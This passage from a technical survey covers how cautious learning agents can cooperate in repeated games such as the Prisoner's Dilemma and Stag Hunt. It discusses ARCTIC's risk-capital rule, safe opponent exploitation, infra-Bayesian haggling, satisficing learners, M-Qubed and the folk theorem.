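2. **Mix the beliefs.** The agent gives the cooperative belief a weight of ε and the adversarial belief a weight of 1 − ε.
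3. **Choose a strategy.** It picks the strategy with the best average result under the mixed belief, taking later rounds into account.
4. **Play.** Both agents act.
5. **Update the capital.** The agent adds what it won above its security value, or subtracts what it lost, up to a maximum capital of 1:

$$\epsilon \leftarrow \min\left(\epsilon + E[u_i(\pi_i, \sigma_{-i})] - v_i,\; 1\right)$$

Here $\pi_i$ is the strategy the agent chose and $\sigma_{-i}$ is what its partner did. The formula averages over the agent's own random choices, so luck doesn't affect the capital. An agent that planned to cooperate half the time and met a defector loses 1/8, whichever action it happened to take. If the agent doesn't randomise, its capital changes as follows, up to the maximum:

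| Result of the round | Prisoner's Dilemma | Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | +1/2 | +3/4 |
| Agent defects, partner cooperates | +3/4 | +1/2 |
| Agent cooperates, partner defects | −1/4 | −1/4 |
| Both defect | 0 | 0 |

An agent that cooperates only while it has capital limits its losses to a patient adversary. If the adversary cooperates once in the Stag Hunt while the agent is still defecting, the agent gains 1/2, enough for two failed attempts at cooperation. After those, the agent has no capital left and goes back to defecting, with an average payoff equal to its security value. If a partner turns hostile after a long period of cooperation, the agent's capital of 1 runs out after four rounds.

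The agent needs little capital, ε, to start cooperating. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agent loses 1/4 in the current round by cooperating, but gains 3/4 in every later round if the partner is friendly. Roman and colleagues discount each later round by a factor of 0.9, so a long future is worth about nine rounds, for a total gain of about 6.75. Cooperating is therefore better once 6.75ε exceeds 1/4, or when ε is above about 0.037.

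An agent with a capital of 0.04 will cooperate and may lose 0.25, which would leave its capital at about -0.21. It then defects until a cooperating partner restores its capital, so its capital can't fall any further. The ε-safety bound for mixed beliefs allows this loss because the bound assumes a total payoff between 0 and 1, while the discounted total here can reach 10, making the permitted loss ten times as large. ARCTIC therefore only roughly follows the principle of risking no more than it has won.

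### How a small stake grows

The growth argument assumes that an agent follows this principle exactly. Let $\alpha_k$ be its probability of cooperating in round *k*. Against a defector, this costs an average of $\alpha_k(P-S)$, with *P* and *S* as defined earlier. The cost must not exceed the initial stake ε plus everything the agent has won so far:

$$\alpha_k \leq \frac{\epsilon + \sum_{t<k} (E[r_t] - v_i)}{P-S}$$

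where $r_t$ is the agent's reward in round *t*. Suppose the partner responds one round later, so that the agent's winnings in round *t* are at most *d* times $\alpha_{t-1}$. From one round to the next, the limit rises only by the newest winnings, which result from cooperation two rounds earlier. If $\tilde\alpha_k$ is the limit in round *k*, then

$$\tilde\alpha_k \leq \tilde\alpha_{k-1} + C\,\tilde\alpha_{k-2}, \qquad C = \frac{d}{P-S}$$

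The constant *C* compares the return on cooperation with the amount at risk. The limit can grow by a factor of at most

$$\Phi_C = \frac{1+\sqrt{1+4C}}{2}$$

per round, because this is the positive number that satisfies $\Phi^2 = \Phi + C$. With *C* = 1, it is the golden ratio, about 1.618. Ten rounds of such growth multiply the starting value by 123, so an agent that can afford to cooperate 1% of the time at first can cooperate fully after about ten rounds. Calculated round by round, the limits are 1%, 1%, 2%, 3%, 5%, 8% and so on, and they pass 100% in the twelfth round.

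A stake one-tenth as large delays full cooperation by only about five rounds. The delay is the same however long the game lasts, so in a 1,000-round game the agent misses about 1% of the possible gain. Roman and colleagues conclude that safety and cooperation conflict sharply in the first few rounds but hardly at all in a long game.

The formula gives an upper limit on growth, because it includes the agent's winnings but not the capital it uses for further cooperation. In the Prisoner's Dilemma used here, *C* is 3, which would allow growth by a factor of 2.3 per round. If the agent stakes all its capital whenever it has any, and its partner defects first and then copies the agent's last move, the agent's chances of cooperating in successive rounds are 1%, 0%, 3%, 0%, 9%, 0%, 27%, 0%, 81%, 0% and then 100%. The agent has to wait a round for each return, so its cooperation triples every two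 rounds, but it still cooperates fully from the eleventh round on.

The partner also has to respond to very small amounts of cooperation. A partner that copies the agent's last move does this on average, but in most individual games an agent with a 1% chance of cooperating never cooperates, so the partner has no cooperation to copy. A partner that responds only to agents that cooperate at least half the time would not cooperate in return. Roman and colleagues acknowledge that their cooperative belief assumes the partner can see the agent's intended probabilities.

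According to *A mechanistic model of trust based on neural information processing* (2024), people often test a stranger by taking small risks first, which limits their losses if they have misplaced their trust, and gradually move to larger ones.

### Scores against friends and defectors

Roman and colleagues first calculated ARCTIC's choices directly in games of 100 rounds, in which 5% of actions were random. The agent quickly began cooperating with a tit-for-tat player in the Prisoner's Dilemma and rarely cooperated with a defector. Two ARCTIC agents built up capital more slowly.

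They then trained neural networks with a policy gradient method. During training, the partner's reward included the agent's reward whenever the agent had cooperated enough. The agents then played the original games, without shared payoffs. The designers had therefore taught the agents to expect cooperation in return for their own.

The tables give each agent's total score over 100 rounds. Ordinary learners had no special beliefs, while trusting agents had only the cooperative belief. An agent can guarantee itself 25 points in either game, and constant mutual cooperation would earn 75 in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 100 in the Stag Hunt.

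Prisoner's Dilemma:

| Agent | With its own kind | With a trusting agent | With a defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learner | 25.0 | 70.3 | 25.0 |
| Trusting agent | 55.2 | 55.2 | 9.9 |
| ARCTIC, no initial capital | 34.1 | 57.8 | 24.8 |
| ARCTIC, initial capital of 1 | 45.4 | 56.2 | 24.6 |

Stag Hunt:

| Agent | With its own kind | With a trusting agent | With a defector |
|---|---|---|---|
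| Ordinary learner | 99.5 | 99.8 | 0.13 |
| Trusting agent | 98.7 | 98.7 | 0.34 |
| ARCTIC, no initial capital | 27.0 | 93.5 | 24.9 |
| ARCTIC, initial capital of 1 | 73.4 | 94.6 | 24.6 |

Ordinary learners cooperate almost perfectly with each other in the Stag Hunt, but they keep hunting when their partner always defects and end up with almost nothing. ARCTIC never loses more than 0.4 points to a defector in either game. However, the hostile opponent in these tests almost always defected. An opponent that cooperated just often enough to keep the agent cooperating would have been a harder test.

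Judging by their scores in the Prisoner's Dilemma, two ARCTIC agents cooperated about 18% of the time without initial capital and 41% with it. They fell short of full cooperation partly because *x* was set to 0.5, which gave them no reason to cooperate more than half the time. If both had cooperated exactly half the time, they would have earned 50 each.

ARCTIC's caution can lower its partner's score more than its own. When an ARCTIC agent without initial capital played the Stag Hunt with an ordinary learner, it scored 94.3 and the learner scored 78.6. These scores are about 5 and 21 points lower, respectively, than those of two ordinary learners playing each other. They are consistent with the learner hunting throughout and ARCTIC joining it in about 79 rounds.

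### Someone has to take the first risk

Two ARCTIC agents with no capital would defect forever if they never acted at random, because mutual defection leaves their capital at zero. They can start cooperating because when one cooperates by accident, the other gains capital, 3/4 in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 1/2 in the Stag Hunt. The smaller gain may be one reason the trained agents did worse together in the Stag Hunt, which should be the easier game. Training probably contributed too, since the agents whose choices Roman and colleagues calculated directly could reach full cooperation in that game within 100 rounds.

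Giving a cautious agent an initial capital of 1 solves most of the problem. When two agents both have it, each gains 11.2 points in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 46.3 in the Stag Hunt, while the extra loss against a defector is only about 0.2 points. If every stranger is either a similar ARCTIC agent or a defector, the initial capital is worthwhile when more than about 1.6% of strangers are ARCTIC agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma, or 0.5% in the Stag Hunt.

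Under the algorithm's rules, one agent with initial capital may be enough to start cooperation. When that agent cooperates in the first round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, its partner gains 3/4, far more than the 0.037 the partner needs to start cooperating.

If the strangers in the Stag Hunt are a mix of defectors and ordinary learners, an ARCTIC agent with initial capital does better than an ordinary learner only when more than about 15% of the strangers are defectors.

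### Where the guarantee comes from

ARCTIC takes its accounting from *Safe Opponent Exploitation* (Ganzfried and Sandholm, 2015), which is about repeated zero-sum games. To exploit a weak opponent, an agent has to leave its equilibrium strategy, which makes the agent exploitable too. Ganzfried and Sandholm once conjectured that no agent could exploit an opponent without risking the amount it could guarantee itself, but they later disproved it (Jeary and Turrini, 2023, *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*).

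Their rule, "Risk What You've Won in Expectation", gives the agent a budget *k* that starts at zero. In each round, the agent considers only *k*-safe strategies, whose expected payoff can fall at most *k* below its security value, the expected payoff it can guarantee against any opponent. It chooses the one that does best against its model of the opponent, then adds its expected payoff for the round, minus its security value, to *k*. The budget therefore never falls below zero. Since *k* is also the total the agent has won in expectation above its security value, its expected total can't fall below what it could have guaranteed.

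The budget grows only if the opponent makes mistakes that would hurt it even against equilibrium play. Ganzfried and Sandholm call these gifts. Matching pennies has none, so Alice can't safely exploit Bob even if he always says heads. An earlier method by McCracken and Bowling used gifts but also added a small, shrinking allowance to the budget every round. But Jeary and Turrini point out that the method's proof of safety covers only games that go on forever.

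Ganzfried (2022) notes in *Safe Equilibrium* that ε-safe strategies are defined only for two-player zero-sum games. The accounting still works in the Prisoner's Dilemma because it only compares the agent's payoffs with a fixed number. But the guarantee is worth less than in a zero-sum game, because the security value is only a third of the payoff from mutual cooperation.

The rule also doesn't guarantee how much the agent will win. *Best of Both Worlds* (Müller, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) provides such a guarantee for symmetric zero-sum games. Its agent mixes a safe strategy with a learning algorithm and doubles the weight on learning whenever the safe strategy does badly enough. The agent's expected loss stays below a constant however long the game lasts, but its winnings from a weak opponent grow in proportion to the number of rounds. If the agent sees only what its own action earned,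 the full result requires a safe strategy that gives every action some chance of being played. Always defecting in the Stag Hunt doesn't meet this condition.

A more direct safeguard is to check each strategy before playing it. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (Li and Huang, 2026) does this in small zero-sum games, including Leduc hold'em, a simplified poker game. The agent calculates the worst possible average result of a complete strategy and rejects the strategy if the loss exceeds a fixed budget. A wrong model of the opponent can therefore reduce the agent's winnings, but it can't push the worst-case average loss over the budget. The agent kept within its budget in all 36,000 hands checked. A method that used the same model but simply mixed in the most profitable reply exceeded the budget 13.6 times over in Leduc. A similar check would prevent ARCTIC's overdrafts by limiting its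 chance of cooperating to four times its capital.

### What an exploiter can still take

ARCTIC protects the agent's security value but not its share of the gains from cooperation. Roman and colleagues acknowledge that an exploiter can keep most of these gains if it leaves the agent slightly more than its security value.

Suppose an ARCTIC agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma has a capital of 1 and *x* = 1, so that it either cooperates fully or not at all. Its partner repeats a cycle of cooperating for one round and defecting for two. The agent's capital falls by 1/4 each time the partner defects and rises by 1/2 each time the partner cooperates, so it never runs out and the agent keeps cooperating. The agent averages 1/4 per round, its security value, while the partner averages about 0.92, more than the 0.75 it would get from mutual cooperation. ARCTIC has no way to insist on a better share,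 unlike a bargaining agent that starts with a high demand and lowers it.

The agent also has to know its security value. If it puts the value at 0.15 when the true value is 0.25, it counts every round of mutual defection as a gain of 0.10 and wastes this imaginary capital on a defector. If it puts the value at 0.35, ten rounds of mutual defection use up an initial capital of 1 before it has risked anything. The value is easy to calculate from a small payoff table, but in a larger environment the agent would have to estimate it.

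A larger environment also makes it less clear what counts as cooperation. Roman and colleagues, in their experiments with trained agents, counted a round as cooperative if the reward was above the security value. They add that when agents can cooperate successfully in many ways, designers have to agree on one or build agents that can adapt.

### Strangers with their own conventions

A stranger may be willing to cooperate but not recognise the agent's attempt. Loftin, Bandyopadhyay and Çelikok (2024), in *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate*, study an outsider that meets a member of an established population in a repeated game. Neither knows the other's payoffs. The members of the population are socially rational in two ways:

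- **Consistency.** Each member does nearly as well as it would have done with the best single action, given how its partner played.
- **Compatibility.** When two members meet, they are very likely to do about as well as in an equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on for both.

Even under these assumptions, which seem favourable, an outsider may not be able to cooperate at the first meeting. Members may recognise each other by an arbitrary handshake, a sequence of opening moves that they also use to signal their preferences. If an outsider gets the handshake wrong, the member switches to a safe learning rule and may never reveal its preferences. In the worst case, the member then gets nothing, although it could have had the highest possible payoff.

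The outsider can prepare by watching members play each other. If there are *N* actions and the handshake takes *k* rounds, there are $N^{2k}$ possible openings. If an outsider has seen *M* of them and is equally likely to meet any of them, its chance of failing is

$$\left(1-\frac{1}{N^k}\right)\left(1-\frac{M}{N^{2k}}\right)$$

With two actions and a five-round handshake, an unprepared outsider fails 97% of the time. To reduce its failure rate to 5%, it must have already seen 972 of the 1,024 possible openings. For a ten-round handshake, it must have seen about 996,000 of about 1.05 million. A small risk budget limits what the outsider loses when it fails, but doesn't help it find the right opening.

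Once the outsider gets past the opening, its task is much easier if its partner is consistent. Loftin and colleagues propose that the outsider imitate a member for a limited number of rounds and then commit to a fixed strategy, chosen so that the partner's best reply gives the partner about as much as it got during the imitation. A consistent partner will do nearly as well as this best reply, so the outsider doesn't have to copy every later move.

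The amount of observation needed therefore depends mainly on how long the outsider has to imitate. With two actions, the largest factor in their bound is 4,096 for five rounds of imitation, but about 6 × 10⁶⁰ for imitating an entire 100-round game.

Both assumptions matter. Members who are compatible but not consistent may punish a single mistake for the rest of the game, so the outsider has to imitate them perfectly. Without compatibility, even unlimited observation of consistent members may not help, because the members themselves may never reach a good outcome.

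Loftin and colleagues define success by what the partner could get in a good equilibrium, which limits how the result applies to the Prisoner's Dilemma. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium in a single round of that game, so two members that always defect count as compatible.

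## Can agents that plan for the worst reach an efficient bargain?

A cautious agent can aim for more than its security value by starting with high demands and lowering them only when its partner doesn't meet them. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of learning agents, proposed such an agent. *Infra-Bayesian haggling*, an essay on the AI alignment research site Alignment Forum, develops the idea and argues that two of these agents will usually reach an efficient bargain. Nobody seems to have proved or tested this, but simpler learners that lower their demands in a similar way have cooperated in simulations.

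### Learning about an equally complex partner

An agent could try to learn exactly how its partner behaves and bargain accordingly. In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that this can work for Bayesian agents, which assign a probability to each possible strategy of the other side and update these probabilities as they play. In an infinitely repeated game where everyone sees every move, such agents eventually play close to a Nash equilibrium. This result requires each agent to start by giving at least a small probability, a "grain of truth", to the strategies the others actually use, as *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) explains.

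Equally complex agents have trouble meeting this condition. Suppose Alice can consider every strategy up to a certain complexity. Her own strategy has to work with all of them, so it is more complex than any of them. If Bob's strategy is as complex as hers, it is too complex for her to consider.

*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth* avoids this problem by giving all agents the same "reflective oracle", an idealised device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult it. With a shared oracle, Bayesian agents do reach Nash equilibria in infinitely repeated games. *Infra-Bayesian haggling* objects that all the agents would have to use the same oracle, out of an enormous number of possible ones.

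Even a Nash equilibrium wouldn't guarantee an efficient bargain. Repeated games usually have many equilibria, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt, one of them is for both players to always defect.

### Hypotheses that leave some behaviour open

An infra-Bayesian agent needs only a partial description of its partner. In the essay, each hypothesis is a small machine with a finite number of states. For each state and each action the agent could take, the machine lists the moves the partner might make, without giving them probabilities. The next state depends on what the agent and its partner both do.

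The value of a hypothesis *h* is the agent's security value against a partner that can do only what *h* allows:

$$V(h) = \max_{\pi} \min_{\sigma \in h} u(\pi, \sigma)$$

Here π is the agent's policy, σ is any partner behaviour that *h* allows, and *u* is the agent's average payoff, with later rounds counting for slightly less. For a patient agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma, some hypotheses have these values:

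| What the partner may do | Agent's best policy | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | Always defect | 1 |
| Cooperates first, then copies the agent's last move | Always cooperate | 3/4 |
| Cooperates in even rounds, does anything in odd rounds | Always defect | 5/8 |
| Does anything | Always defect | 1/4 |

Every agent falls back on its last hypothesis, which the essay calls "top". Because the agent's policies don't randomise, top guarantees a lower payoff in some games than the best randomised strategy would. In matching pennies, top guarantees 0, while tossing a coin guarantees 1/2 on average.

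Random behaviour fits poorly into this scheme. If a partner defects at random in 1% of rounds, the closest definite hypothesis is that the partner cooperates 99 times and then defects once, and a defection at any other time refutes that hypothesis.

### The algorithm

Each agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses and a prior, which gives each hypothesis a probability. The agents can have different lists and different priors. Each agent then does the following:

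1. It finds the hypotheses that fit everything it has seen so far.
2. Among these, it finds the ones with the highest value.
3. It picks one of them at random, in proportion to their prior probabilities.
4. It works out the policy with the best worst-case result under that hypothesis.
5. It follows this policy until its partner does something the hypothesis rules out, and then goes back to step 1.

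The agent chooses its most favorable hypothesis, then plans for the worst case under that hypothesis. It therefore starts with the highest demand that any of its hypotheses allows, and each time a hypothesis is refuted, it either keeps its demand or lowers it.

Suppose an agent with the four hypotheses in the table meets a partner that plays tit-for-tat. The agent first assumes that the partner always cooperates, so it defects. The partner cooperates in the first round and defects in the second, which refutes this hypothesis. The agent then assumes that the partner copies its last move, so it cooperates from the third round on. The partner defects once more and cooperates from then on. If the partner had always defected, the agent would have dropped its first two hypotheses after one round and the third after two, and then kept defecting.

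If the partner cooperates until the first defection and then defects forever, the opening defection would limit the agent to an average of at most 1/4 per round from then on. The essay therefore requires every hypothesis to be "resettable", meaning the agent can return to the starting state from any state.

### What the essay proves

If one of the agent's hypotheses is true, a sufficiently patient agent gets at least the value of that hypothesis. For any true hypothesis *h*, the proof gives the bound

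$$u \geq V(h) - 3(1-\gamma)\,|H|\,N^2 D$$

where γ is the weight of each round relative to the one before, |*H*| is the number of hypotheses, *N* is the largest number of states in any of them, and *D* is the gap between the agent's highest and lowest payoffs.

The agent always acts on a hypothesis whose value is at least as high as that of the true one. Until a false hypothesis is refuted, its predictions hold, so the agent gets roughly the payoff it expected. The agent loses payoff only around refutations and while it moves between states, and the bound limits the total loss.

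The bound is useful only for extremely patient agents. With 1,000 hypotheses of up to ten states and payoffs between 0 and 1, it guarantees a shortfall below 0.01 only if the agent looks about 30 million rounds ahead. A complete list of such hypotheses would be much longer than 1,000, since there are about 387 million ways to specify a three-state hypothesis for a game with two actions per player, though many of them are equivalent.

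Since the hypothesis top is always true, the result guarantees a patient agent at least the fallback against every partner. It guarantees more only if a better hypothesis is also true of the partner. Another haggling agent keeps changing its behaviour, so it may not fit any of the better hypotheses. The essay therefore needs a separate argument that two haggling agents will cooperate, and that argument is only a conjecture.

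### Passwords in the Stag Hunt

In the Stag Hunt, both agents start by demanding 1, the payoff for hunting together. An agent never returns to a refuted hypothesis, so it needs many different hypotheses with this value to keep trying. The essay uses "password" hypotheses, such as "if I play hare, stag, hare, my partner will then hunt stag for as long as I do". Under such a hypothesis, the partner may do anything until the agent finishes the password.

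Suppose Alice picks a password with three moves and Bob picks one with five. Alice starts hunting in the fourth round, when Bob still has two moves left. If either of those moves is hare, it refutes Alice's hypothesis, and she picks another password. Once both finish their passwords in the same round, each sees the other hunt as expected, and they hunt together from then on.

Neither agent knows the other's password or needs to, whereas the outsiders in Loftin and colleagues' model had to get a handshake right. The passwords only give the agents more chances to start hunting at the same time.

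The essay conjectures that this works in any game with a single Pareto-efficient outcome, for any number of players. The chance of reaching that outcome should approach 100% as the agents consider larger hypotheses, provided that passwords keep at least a fixed share of each agent's prior and vary enough in length. The informal argument is that the number of passwords grows much faster than the number of ways the agents can be out of step, so the agents' passwords should coincide before they run out.

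A haggling agent could lose a lot during its search. ARCTIC stops cooperating when it has used up its risk capital, but a haggling agent keeps going until it has refuted every hypothesis with a value above its fallback. If hunting alone carries a large penalty, the agent may incur it many times.

### Haggling in the Prisoner's Dilemma

Each agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma most wants to exploit the other, and the hypothesis that its partner always cooperates is very simple. Both therefore start by demanding a payoff close to 1 and defecting. They soon find that this hypothesis is wrong and move on to slightly less ambitious ones, in which they cooperate some of the time.

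The agents can't settle as long as their demands are incompatible. If both demand 0.9, for instance, no sequence of moves can satisfy them, because the highest possible average for the pair is 3/4 each. How they settle depends on how quickly each lowers its demand, which in turn depends on its prior. With the payoffs used here, the essay's scenarios look like this:

| First agent's prior | Result | Average payoffs |
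|---|---|---|
| Similar to the second agent's | Both cooperate in most rounds | About 0.75 each |
| Slightly fewer ambitious hypotheses | Both usually cooperate, but the second sometimes defects | For example, 0.6 and 0.8 |
| Far fewer ambitious hypotheses | Most likely, both always defect | 0.25 each |
| Far fewer ambitious hypotheses | Less likely, the first always cooperates and the second usually defects | 0.25 and about 0.92 |

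In the second row, the second agent defects on a cooperator in one round out of five. A somewhat more stubborn agent therefore gets a larger share, which would give designers a reason to make their agents stubborn. But if one agent is much more stubborn than the other, the less stubborn agent may fall back on the hypothesis top before they agree. Because top is simple and nothing can refute it, the less stubborn agent then defects forever.

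The essay conjectures that any two haggling agents either reach a nearly Pareto-efficient outcome, or one of them gets only its minimax payoff, the lowest payoff the other can force on it, while the other does as well as it can given that.

Even agents with compatible demands may fail to settle. By the time their demands are low enough, they may have accidentally refuted many of the passwords they need. They also have to agree on timing. To cooperate in four rounds out of five, both must expect the exception in the same round. The essay suggests looser hypotheses that allow small deviations, but doesn't show that there would be enough of these hypotheses.

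Fallback play does less harm in some other games. Suppose two agents prefer different pubs but would rather be together than apart. If both haggle, they should end up alternating between the pubs. If one insists on its favourite instead, the other does best by joining it, and the result is still efficient. According to the essay, agents that favour simple hypotheses should also favour simple agreements, much as people asked to put the letters A, B and C in the same order as each other will mostly choose ABC.

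### Why three players are harder

When there are more than two players, some can form a coalition that locks in its members' demands and leaves the others to adapt. The essay gives two examples of what can go wrong.

In the first, three players divide a cake, and each names one of the others. If two name each other, they get 5/12 each and the third gets nothing. If no two players name each other, everyone gets 1/3. All three start by demanding 5/12, and they keep trying until two of them succeed. The result is Pareto-efficient, because any change would hurt at least one of the two who paired up. But a player with an equal chance of ending up in any position can expect only 5/18, or about 0.28, which is less than the 1/3 they would all get if they avoided pairing up.

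In the second example, the players miss an outcome that would be better for all of them. Alice, Bob and Charlie each ask for 1, 2 or 3. They get what they ask for if their requests are (3, 3, 1) or (1, 1, 3). If Alice and Bob both ask for 2, they get it and Charlie gets nothing, whatever he asks for. All other requests give everyone 0. The players start by asking for 3 and lower their demands at a similar rate. Alice and Bob reach 2 together and stop there, so the result is (2, 2, 0) instead of (3, 3, 1).

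Haggling also depends on meeting the same partner again. Players who face a new opponent each round have nobody to lock in an agreement with, and according to the essay, this case needs a new idea.

### How strong is the case for haggling?

Kosoy, who guided the writing of the essay, wrote in a later review that "the argument is pretty informal and there is not even a rigorous conjecture". Kosoy describes haggling as potentially important but unsettled, and leaves open whether games with more than two players always have an efficient outcome that haggling agents could settle on.

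The argument also relies on each agent having a finite list of hypotheses, so that it eventually stops searching. If the agents kept adding hypotheses, each would sometimes break off cooperation to try for a better bargain, which could refute its partner's hypothesis. The essay expresses the hope that the agents would return to cooperation each time.

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built a working infra-Bayesian learner and tested it on simple slot machines and on Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor fills a box according to what it expects the agent to do. The learner doesn't bargain or play repeated games against another learner.

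One experiment shows how caution can help and hurt. One arm of a machine gives 1 point 70% of the time, and the other does so 30% of the time. In risky worlds, the better arm also occasionally loses 1,000 points. The infra-Bayesian agent doesn't assign a probability to being in a risky world and plans for the worse possibility. When 99% of worlds were risky, its catastrophe rate was 4%, compared with 65% for a Bayesian agent that expected only 1% to be risky. A Bayesian agent with the correct expectation did just as well as the infra-Bayesian one. When only 1% of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent typically fell 39.6 points short of the best policy, compared with 0.4 points for a correctly informed Bayesian agent.

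A haggling agent would behave very differently here, because it would start by assuming that the world is safe and might discover the trap only by losing 1,000 points. The results of Aryal and colleagues therefore provide little evidence about whether haggling works.

### Satisficing learners

Kosoy notes in a review that older "aspiration-based" learners resemble haggling agents. These learners satisfice, economist Herbert Simon's term for settling for something good enough. Karandikar, Mookherjee and colleagues (1998) studied two players who each keep an aspiration level, the payoff they currently hope for. A player considers changing its action only when its payoff falls below this level. Karandikar and colleagues proved that if aspirations adjust slowly and are rarely disturbed at random, both players eventually cooperate most of the time in games that include the Prisoner's Dilemma.

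Stimpson and Goodrich (2003), in *Learning To Cooperate in a Social Dilemma*, extended the method to more players and actions. Their agent repeats its last action if the payoff was at least as high as its aspiration α, and otherwise picks an action at random. After each round, it moves its aspiration slightly towards the payoff *r* it has just received:

$$\alpha \leftarrow \lambda\alpha + (1-\lambda)r$$

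With λ close to 1, the aspiration changes slowly. The agent doesn't need to know the payoff table or see what the others do.

Suppose two such agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma and both start with aspirations above 1. No outcome is good enough, so they act at random and their aspirations fall. An agent with an aspiration between 3/4 and 1 is satisfied only when it exploits its partner, but then the partner gets 0 and soon changes its action. Once both aspirations are just below 3/4, mutual cooperation is the only outcome that satisfies both agents. They need eight to ten more rounds on average to find it, and then they stay there. If λ is 0.99, their aspirations hardly change during those rounds, so the aspirations are unlikely to fall to 1/4, where mutual defection would also be good enough.

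Stimpson and Goodrich tested the method in a game where each player divides a number of units between itself and the group. Each player earns 1 if everyone contributes all their units, and 0 if no one contributes any. Two satisficing agents usually ended up at or near full contribution, even with up to 20 units to divide, while Q-learners usually contributed nothing. But the satisficing agents did worse in larger groups. With ten agents and a moderate number of units, their average payoff fell towards 0.5, the same as for completely random contributions.

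A satisficing agent can also learn to defend itself. Stimpson and Goodrich proved that if the other players never contribute, the agent will stop contributing too, with a probability that the designer can bring as close to 100% as they like by raising λ. With ten units to divide, their bound gives a probability of at least 59% for λ = 0.99 and more than 99.99% for λ = 0.999, but learning takes about ten times as long with the higher value.

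A cleverer opponent can still exploit the agent through a trick that *Satisficing Multi-Agent Learning* (Crandall and Goodrich, 2008) calls pumping. The opponent first exploits the agent until its aspiration is so low that it settles for its maximin action. The opponent then lets the agent earn more, which raises its aspiration again. The agent becomes dissatisfied and starts acting at random, so the opponent can exploit it again. Crandall and Goodrich designed a variant called SALT that occasionally changes its aspiration and learns which levels bring high payoffs. They proved that, with high probability, its long-run average payoff is close to what its best fixed action guarantees.

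### High hopes with a maximin floor

M-Qubed, which Crandall and Goodrich (2011) present in *Learning to compete, coordinate, and cooperate in repeated games using reinforcement learning*, combines high initial hopes with a stricter safeguard. It is a form of Q-learning in which the agent remembers the last move of each player, so it can learn how its own actions affect what its partner does next. It knows its own payoffs but not its partner's. Three rules guide its choices:

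- **Hope.** The agent starts by assuming that every action will bring the highest possible payoff forever. Its estimates fall as it gains experience, so it keeps trying new possibilities until one is about as good as the best it still hopes for.
- **Best response.** It usually picks the action with the highest estimate, but plays its maximin strategy if no estimate is above its maximin value.
- **Caution.** It keeps track of how far its total payoff has fallen below what maximin play guarantees. If this loss ever reaches a set tolerance, it plays its maximin strategy from then on.

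The last rule ensures that the agent's long-run average payoff can't fall below its maximin value. Minimax-Q is equally safe but has no rule for seeking a higher payoff. In games with two actions, M-Qubed's tolerance was between 200 and 400 points, while ARCTIC's risk capital never exceeds 1. But spread over the 300,000 rounds of each test game, M-Qubed's tolerance is at most about 0.001 points per round.

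Crandall and Goodrich judged cooperation by the Nash bargaining solution, the outcome with the highest product of both agents' gains over their maximin values. Two M-Qubed agents came close to it in nine of ten games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt. They fell short in the tenth, where agents have to take turns to earn anything, but they learned to take turns when they could remember more moves.

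In a tournament of 17 learning algorithms across twelve games, M-Qubed had the highest average payoff, 0.616, just ahead of an ordinary learner with 0.600. It also came first in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but its average there was only 0.301. Mutual cooperation gave each player 0.6 and mutual defection 0.2, so most of its partners evidently didn't cooperate much.

Crandall and Goodrich also simulated populations in which the more successful algorithms spread. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the simpler satisficing learner ended up with 98.6% of the population and M-Qubed with 1.4%. In random games that mixed common and conflicting interests, M-Qubed took over the whole population. In games of pure conflict, M-Qubed had the highest average payoff and the satisficing learner had the second lowest.

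M-Qubed cooperated mainly because it started with high estimates of its future payoffs. When Crandall and Goodrich replaced these with random starting values, its average share of the population fell to almost zero in games with some common interest. Without the maximin strategy, two copies cooperated about as well as before, but an opponent that knew the agent's strategy could exploit it.

M-Qubed still had trouble with stubborn partners. It came tenth in a game much like the one with the two pubs and eleventh in a similar coordination game. The most successful algorithms in both games kept playing the action that could bring them their highest payoff and left it to their partners to give in.

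## Can cooperation arise when no shared payoff is built in?

Selfish agents with no stake in each other's payoffs can still cooperate if they expect to meet again, because defecting now may lose them their partner's cooperation later. Even so, ordinary learning agents usually end up defecting. Researchers have led them to cooperate by changing how they learn, adding a specially trained agent, or enforcing agreements from outside.

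### The threat of future defection

The main result about repeated games is the folk theorem, which applies when players repeat a game without a known end. If the players are patient enough, an equilibrium can yield almost any average payoffs possible in the game, as long as each player gets more than the lowest payoff the others can force on it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that lowest payoff is the security value of 1/4.

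Suppose two agents both cooperate until the other defects and then defect forever, a strategy called grim trigger. Let γ, the discount factor, be the weight of each round relative to the one before. An agent that always cooperates gets 3/4 in every round, while an agent that defects gets 1 once and 1/4 from then on. Cooperating is at least as good if

$$\frac{3/4}{1-\gamma} \;\geq\; 1 + \frac{\gamma/4}{1-\gamma}$$

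which simplifies to γ ≥ 1/3. The discount factor can also stand for the chance that there will be another round, so a one-in-three chance of meeting again is enough. Tit-for-tat requires the same patience here, because a single defection gains 1/4 now and costs 3/4 in the next round.

The theorem shows only that cooperation is possible. Patient agents could also settle into always defecting, or into a pattern where one cooperates in every round and the other in only 40% of rounds, with average payoffs of 0.3 and 0.9 respectively.

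An agent that fears retaliation expects its partner to defect only in response to its own defection. A worst-case agent expects its partner to defect whatever the agent does, so it has no reason to cooperate. An agent can be very suspicious and still have reason to cooperate. Suppose it gives weight *w* to a partner that always defects and the remaining weight to one that plays grim trigger. Cooperating in the first round is worthwhile if *w* is at most (3γ − 1)/(2γ), which is 50% when γ is 0.5 and 94% when γ is 0.9.

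### Cooperating because others might notice

Fear of retaliation can also lead to cooperation in a game that people play only once. In *Translucent Players*, Capraro and Halpern (2018) consider an agent that intends to cooperate but is tempted to switch. It believes that its partner would notice the switch with probability α and defect in response. It also believes that a partner who notices nothing will cooperate with probability β.

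If cooperating costs the agent *c* and gives its partner *b*, the agent expects to gain β*b* − *c* by cooperating and (1 − α)β*b* by defecting. It should therefore cooperate if

$$\alpha\beta b \geq c$$

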